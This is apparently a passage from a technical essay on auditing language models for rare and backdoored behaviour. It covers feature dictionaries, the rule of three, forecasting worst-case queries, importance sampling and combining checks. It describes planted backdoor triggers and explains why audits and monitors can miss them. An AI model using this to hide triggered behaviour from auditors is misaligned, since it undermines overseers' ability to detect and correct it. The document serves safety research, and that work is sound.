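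No number of passed tests can establish that a model never does something, because that is a claim about every possible input, and one bad output would refute it. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) classes such claims as Π₁, the logical notation for statements that something holds in every case, and compares a system that has only passed its tests to a lucky guesser. A complete list of features would replace the endless set of inputs with a finite set of things to check.

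The long tail of rare features makes that list impractical, mainly because it is hard to learn the latents and find examples of them. For a feature present on one token in a billion, collecting 140 examples takes about 140 billion tokens. Describing the latents is easier. Olah's coffee-shop estimate implied a dictionary of over a billion live latents. At the prices Paulo and colleagues gave, describing a billion latents would cost about $200,000 and scoring the descriptions about $5.9 million, which a large AI company could afford.

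Nobody would know when the list was complete, either, because the frequency rule predicts which concepts a dictionary of a given size will miss, but not how many rarer concepts the model has. In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Olah suggested studying the rarest features indirectly, as astronomers study dark matter through its effects.

A complete list of features might still not reveal the danger. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an essay on an online forum, criticises reliance on such a list under the name "enumerative safety", although its author has since become less sure that listing the features is infeasible. One difficulty is that few features are dangerous on their own. A model needs some representation of lying to follow the plot of a novel, for example. In one of the backdoors that De Schamphelaere and colleagues planted, "Norway" set off "rage, hate, destroy".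 Neither the entry for Norway nor the one for rage would look suspicious in a full list, because the danger lies in the connection between them. Checking every pair for such connections would mean examining about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs in a model with a billion features.

### Explained variance and rare features

The share of variance that a dictionary explains is an average over tokens, like an NLA's reconstruction score, so a rare feature hardly affects it either. Leaving out a feature that fires on one token in a million and carries half of that token's variance lowers the total by about

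$$10^{-6} \times 0.5 = 5 \times 10^{-7} = 0.00005\%$$

The calculation assumes that the token's activation varies about as much as any other token's. A dictionary that explained 99% of the variance could still lack 20,000 features of this kind. If each missing feature fired once in a billion tokens and accounted for a tenth of the variance on the token where it fired, the dictionary could lack 100 million of them.

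The sample used to score a dictionary may not contain a rare feature at all. A feature active on one in a million tokens has a 90% chance of never occurring in a sample of 100,000 tokens, and if it never occurs, its absence from the dictionary has no effect on the score.

On the token where the feature does occur, a dictionary without it can explain only about half of the variance, even if it reconstructs other tokens well. Auditors could therefore look at the worst-reconstructed tokens in their transcripts as well as the average. Some ordinary tokens will also be badly reconstructed, so auditors would need to read the passage to judge whether a large error is a sign of danger.

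### The rule of three

Suppose an auditor has a latent that reliably detects a dangerous feature, and it never fires in the audit. If the feature is present on a share *q* of tokens, and the tokens are independent, the chance of seeing no firings in *n* tokens is

$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-qn}$$

This drops to 5% when *qn* is about 3. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that

$$q < \frac{3}{n}$$

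Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no firings in 10 million tokens, the rate is below three in 10 million. That sounds tiny, but in a deployment of a trillion tokens it allows up to

$$3 \times 10^{-7} \times 10^{12} = 300{,}000$$

firings. To bring the limit down to one expected firing, the auditor would have to examine three trillion tokens, three times as many as the deployment itself. The limit also rises if the latent misses cases. If it fires on only half of the tokens where the feature is present, the feature could occur 600,000 times.

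Tokens in the same conversation are not independent. Suppose the 10 million tokens come from 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, and whatever activates the feature is either present throughout a conversation or absent from it. The auditor then has 10,000 independent observations, so the limit is three conversations in 10,000. A trillion-token deployment contains a billion such conversations, so the feature could be active in up to 300,000 of them, and on all 300 million of their tokens.

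Triggers cause a worse problem, because how often a trigger appears in an audit may be unrelated to how often it appears in deployment. Someone who knows that 864 sets off a backdoor can type it as often as they like. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts the number of failures in deployment by multiplying a measured failure rate by the number of queries. It warns that this formula assumes independent queries under fixed conditions, so it doesn't model correlated, adaptive or adversarial behaviour.

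### Forecasting from the worst queries

Dorman and Gillman (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in deployment. For this reason, several groups are trying to estimate how likely such events are before anyone has observed one.

Jones and colleagues extend a line through the ten highest scores in a small test. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, with both sets of queries drawn from the same source.

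Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got worse results on real prompts. They took user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. Their forecasts were too low for all eleven models.

A forecast can fail when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks, such as, in an extreme case, a secret trigger. A better forecasting formula can't help if the model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones.

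Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, then fine-tune the model so that a line extrapolated from the small test predicts the worst deployment scores. In a game where a model must not reveal a password, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. But the training inputs included the rare kind of attack that made the original forecasts fail. The researchers tested only kinds of task the model had trained on, so the result does not show that forecasts would improve for a trigger nobody thought to include.

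### Estimating low probabilities

Forecasts depend on knowing how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a cheaper way to measure this. They push the model's activations in a direction that makes harmful answers more likely, collect *k* answers from this unsafe version, and correct for the change:

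$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the original model would give answer $x_i$, $q(x_i)$ is the unsafe version's probability, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 500 answers are harmful, and each harmful answer is 2,000 times less likely to come from the original model than from the unsafe version. The estimate is then 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need 10,000 answers on average to produce a harmful one.

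This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The estimate for a single query can depend heavily on its wording. For one request about making someone feel inferior, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹². Among 25 rewordings of that request, the highest estimate was 0.0015, which is 300 million times higher. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the judge's mistakes carry over into its estimates.

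Another approach is to estimate how likely a random input is to produce a particular output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for this on language models with one to four layers. They chose tokens that the models output on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion samples. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

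One type of method used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced a given token. Another type recorded activations from ordinary inputs, split each into two parts, and recombined the parts as if they were independent, so that *n* real activations gave *n*² artificial ones. It then counted how many of these would produce the token. Both types beat ordinary sampling, and the search methods were the more accurate of the two.

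Wu and Hilton still see a reason to develop methods that don't search for inputs. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that produced a particular hash would be infeasible, but the probability of that hash would be easy to estimate by treating the hashes as random. They suggest applying such methods to models that behave well only in training. An auditor would define a distribution that gives some probability to every input the model might receive in deployment, then estimate how likely a catastrophic action is.

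This remains a distant goal. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested the 2024 methods on the same small models. For the rarest outputs, the search methods often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero, while the recombination method overestimated. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of likelier steps, each bringing the activation closer to producing the target. For example, if each of nine steps has a probability of one in ten, the probability of the whole event is one in a billion. The new method's estimates centred more closely on the true values but were more scattered, and some were far too low. Parulekar and Liu point out that an auditor worried about catastrophes might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

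*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a description of the input distribution and uses the network's weights to calculate how its averages, correlations and higher-order statistics change at each layer, without running any inputs. In simple networks with random weights, the error was under 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000. The calculation took about as much computing power as running 5,695 samples, which would almost certainly have contained no example of an event that rare. The method has good guarantees only for random networks. Wu and colleagues expect that trained networks, or ones that have been deliberately tampered with, will require information about how they were trained or altered.

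All these methods require someone to define the harmful output first. They could help an auditor estimate the risk of a known kind of failure, but they don't identify failures that nobody has thought of.

### Reporting what a dictionary covers

Auditors could make their claims about internal features more informative by reporting how many latents they have described at each firing rate. Suppose that an invented dictionary of a million latents has these results on a stated collection of web text:

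| Firing rate | Latents | Share with tested descriptions | Total firings per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10⁻³ | 5,000 | 90% | 50 |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | 400,000 | 95% | 40 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | 400,000 | 10% | 0.4 |
| Below 10⁻⁷, or never seen | 195,000 | 0% | Under 0.02 |

If the described latents in each row fire as often as the others in that row, the descriptions cover 92% of firings but only 42% of latents. Nearly all the rare latents lack a tested description, which neither figure shows. Even the table leaves out features that have no latent. To estimate how many such features there are, auditors could repeat the test that Templeton and colleagues ran with elements and cities, and report how rare a concept has to be before the dictionary usually lacks a latent for it.

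Counting the descriptions is easy, but testing more of them takes a lot of compute because rare latents require long scans. A single scan can, however, collect examples for every latent at once.

Auditors could save money by describing only the latents that fire in the transcripts they are auditing. In an audit of 100,000 tokens, a latent with a firing rate of one in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing, so most of the latents in the third row would need no description. In an audit of 10 million tokens, nearly all of them would appear, so auditors would save little. The examples used to write the descriptions would still have to come from a larger scan, because a rare latent might fire only once in the transcripts. These descriptions could support a claim about those transcripts, but the auditor would have no description of a latent that first fires in deployment.

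Flagging activity on undescribed latents would at least show where explanations are missing. But in the invented dictionary, these latents together fire more than seven times per token, mostly because of the small undescribed share in the top two rows. Even the third row alone would produce about 3,600 flags in a transcript of 10,000 tokens. An auditor would have to choose among them, perhaps by looking for latents that fire in many more transcripts than expected from their usual rate. Some will do so only because agents write more code than the average web page contains. Comparing the transcripts with similar ones from a model already thought to be safe would remove many of these false leads, but it would require a second set of transcripts and would hide any problem the two models share.

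Anthropic's experiment with text about biological weapons suggests that training a dictionary on high-risk text can add latents for neglected subjects. This only helps with subjects that someone has chosen to include. Firing rates in such a dictionary are measured on that text, so an auditor should report them separately from rates on web text.

### Completeness or one check among several

Researchers disagree about whether to keep pursuing a complete account of a model. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) presented work on superposition as the foundation for much larger aspirations. In 2024 Olah listed five further hurdles to a mechanistic understanding of neural networks and saw plausible ways to make progress on many of them. The argument for seeking a complete account is that checks designed for known problems can't be relied on to catch unknown ones. A partial explanation may omit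 the part that matters, and the explained part may not reveal the omission.

Barez and colleagues also worry that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding could fail unexpectedly. But their survey treats mechanistic interpretability as one methodology among many, and distinguishes "ambitious" research, which aims for complete understanding, from "pragmatic" research, which aims for useful safety interventions. A tool can be useful for pragmatic research without covering every feature. For example, an NLA helped Anthropic's researchers find the mismatched training data behind an early Claude model's unexpected use of Russian, although it leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

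Jones and colleagues also argue for combining methods that depend on different assumptions. Searching directly for prompts that cause a behaviour can turn up cases too rare to matter, or miss real ones by searching among the wrong prompts. Forecasting avoids that search but relies on the test queries resembling those in deployment.

The work of Wu and colleagues suggests another kind of completeness, since their calculation accounts for the whole input distribution without anyone naming a single feature. They conjecture that a method that reasons from a network's internal mechanisms can estimate its behaviour as well as any other method, if it also has information about how training selected the weights. If that proved true for large language models, an auditor might be able to bound the probability of a specified harmful action without reading a billion feature descriptions. So far, they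 have shown this kind of advantage only in random networks.

An auditor working with today's tools has to combine incomplete checks, and the benefit depends on whether they fail for different reasons. If two checks each miss 30% of hidden behaviours, together they miss only 9% when their failures are independent, but still 30% when they miss the same behaviours. Reading a model's answers and running an SAE on the same transcripts are likely to fail together when the transcripts don't contain a behaviour's trigger. The fine-tuning test that Kane and colleagues developed doesn't need the trigger, so it could catch a behaviour that the other two miss, provided the auditor has thought of that behaviour.
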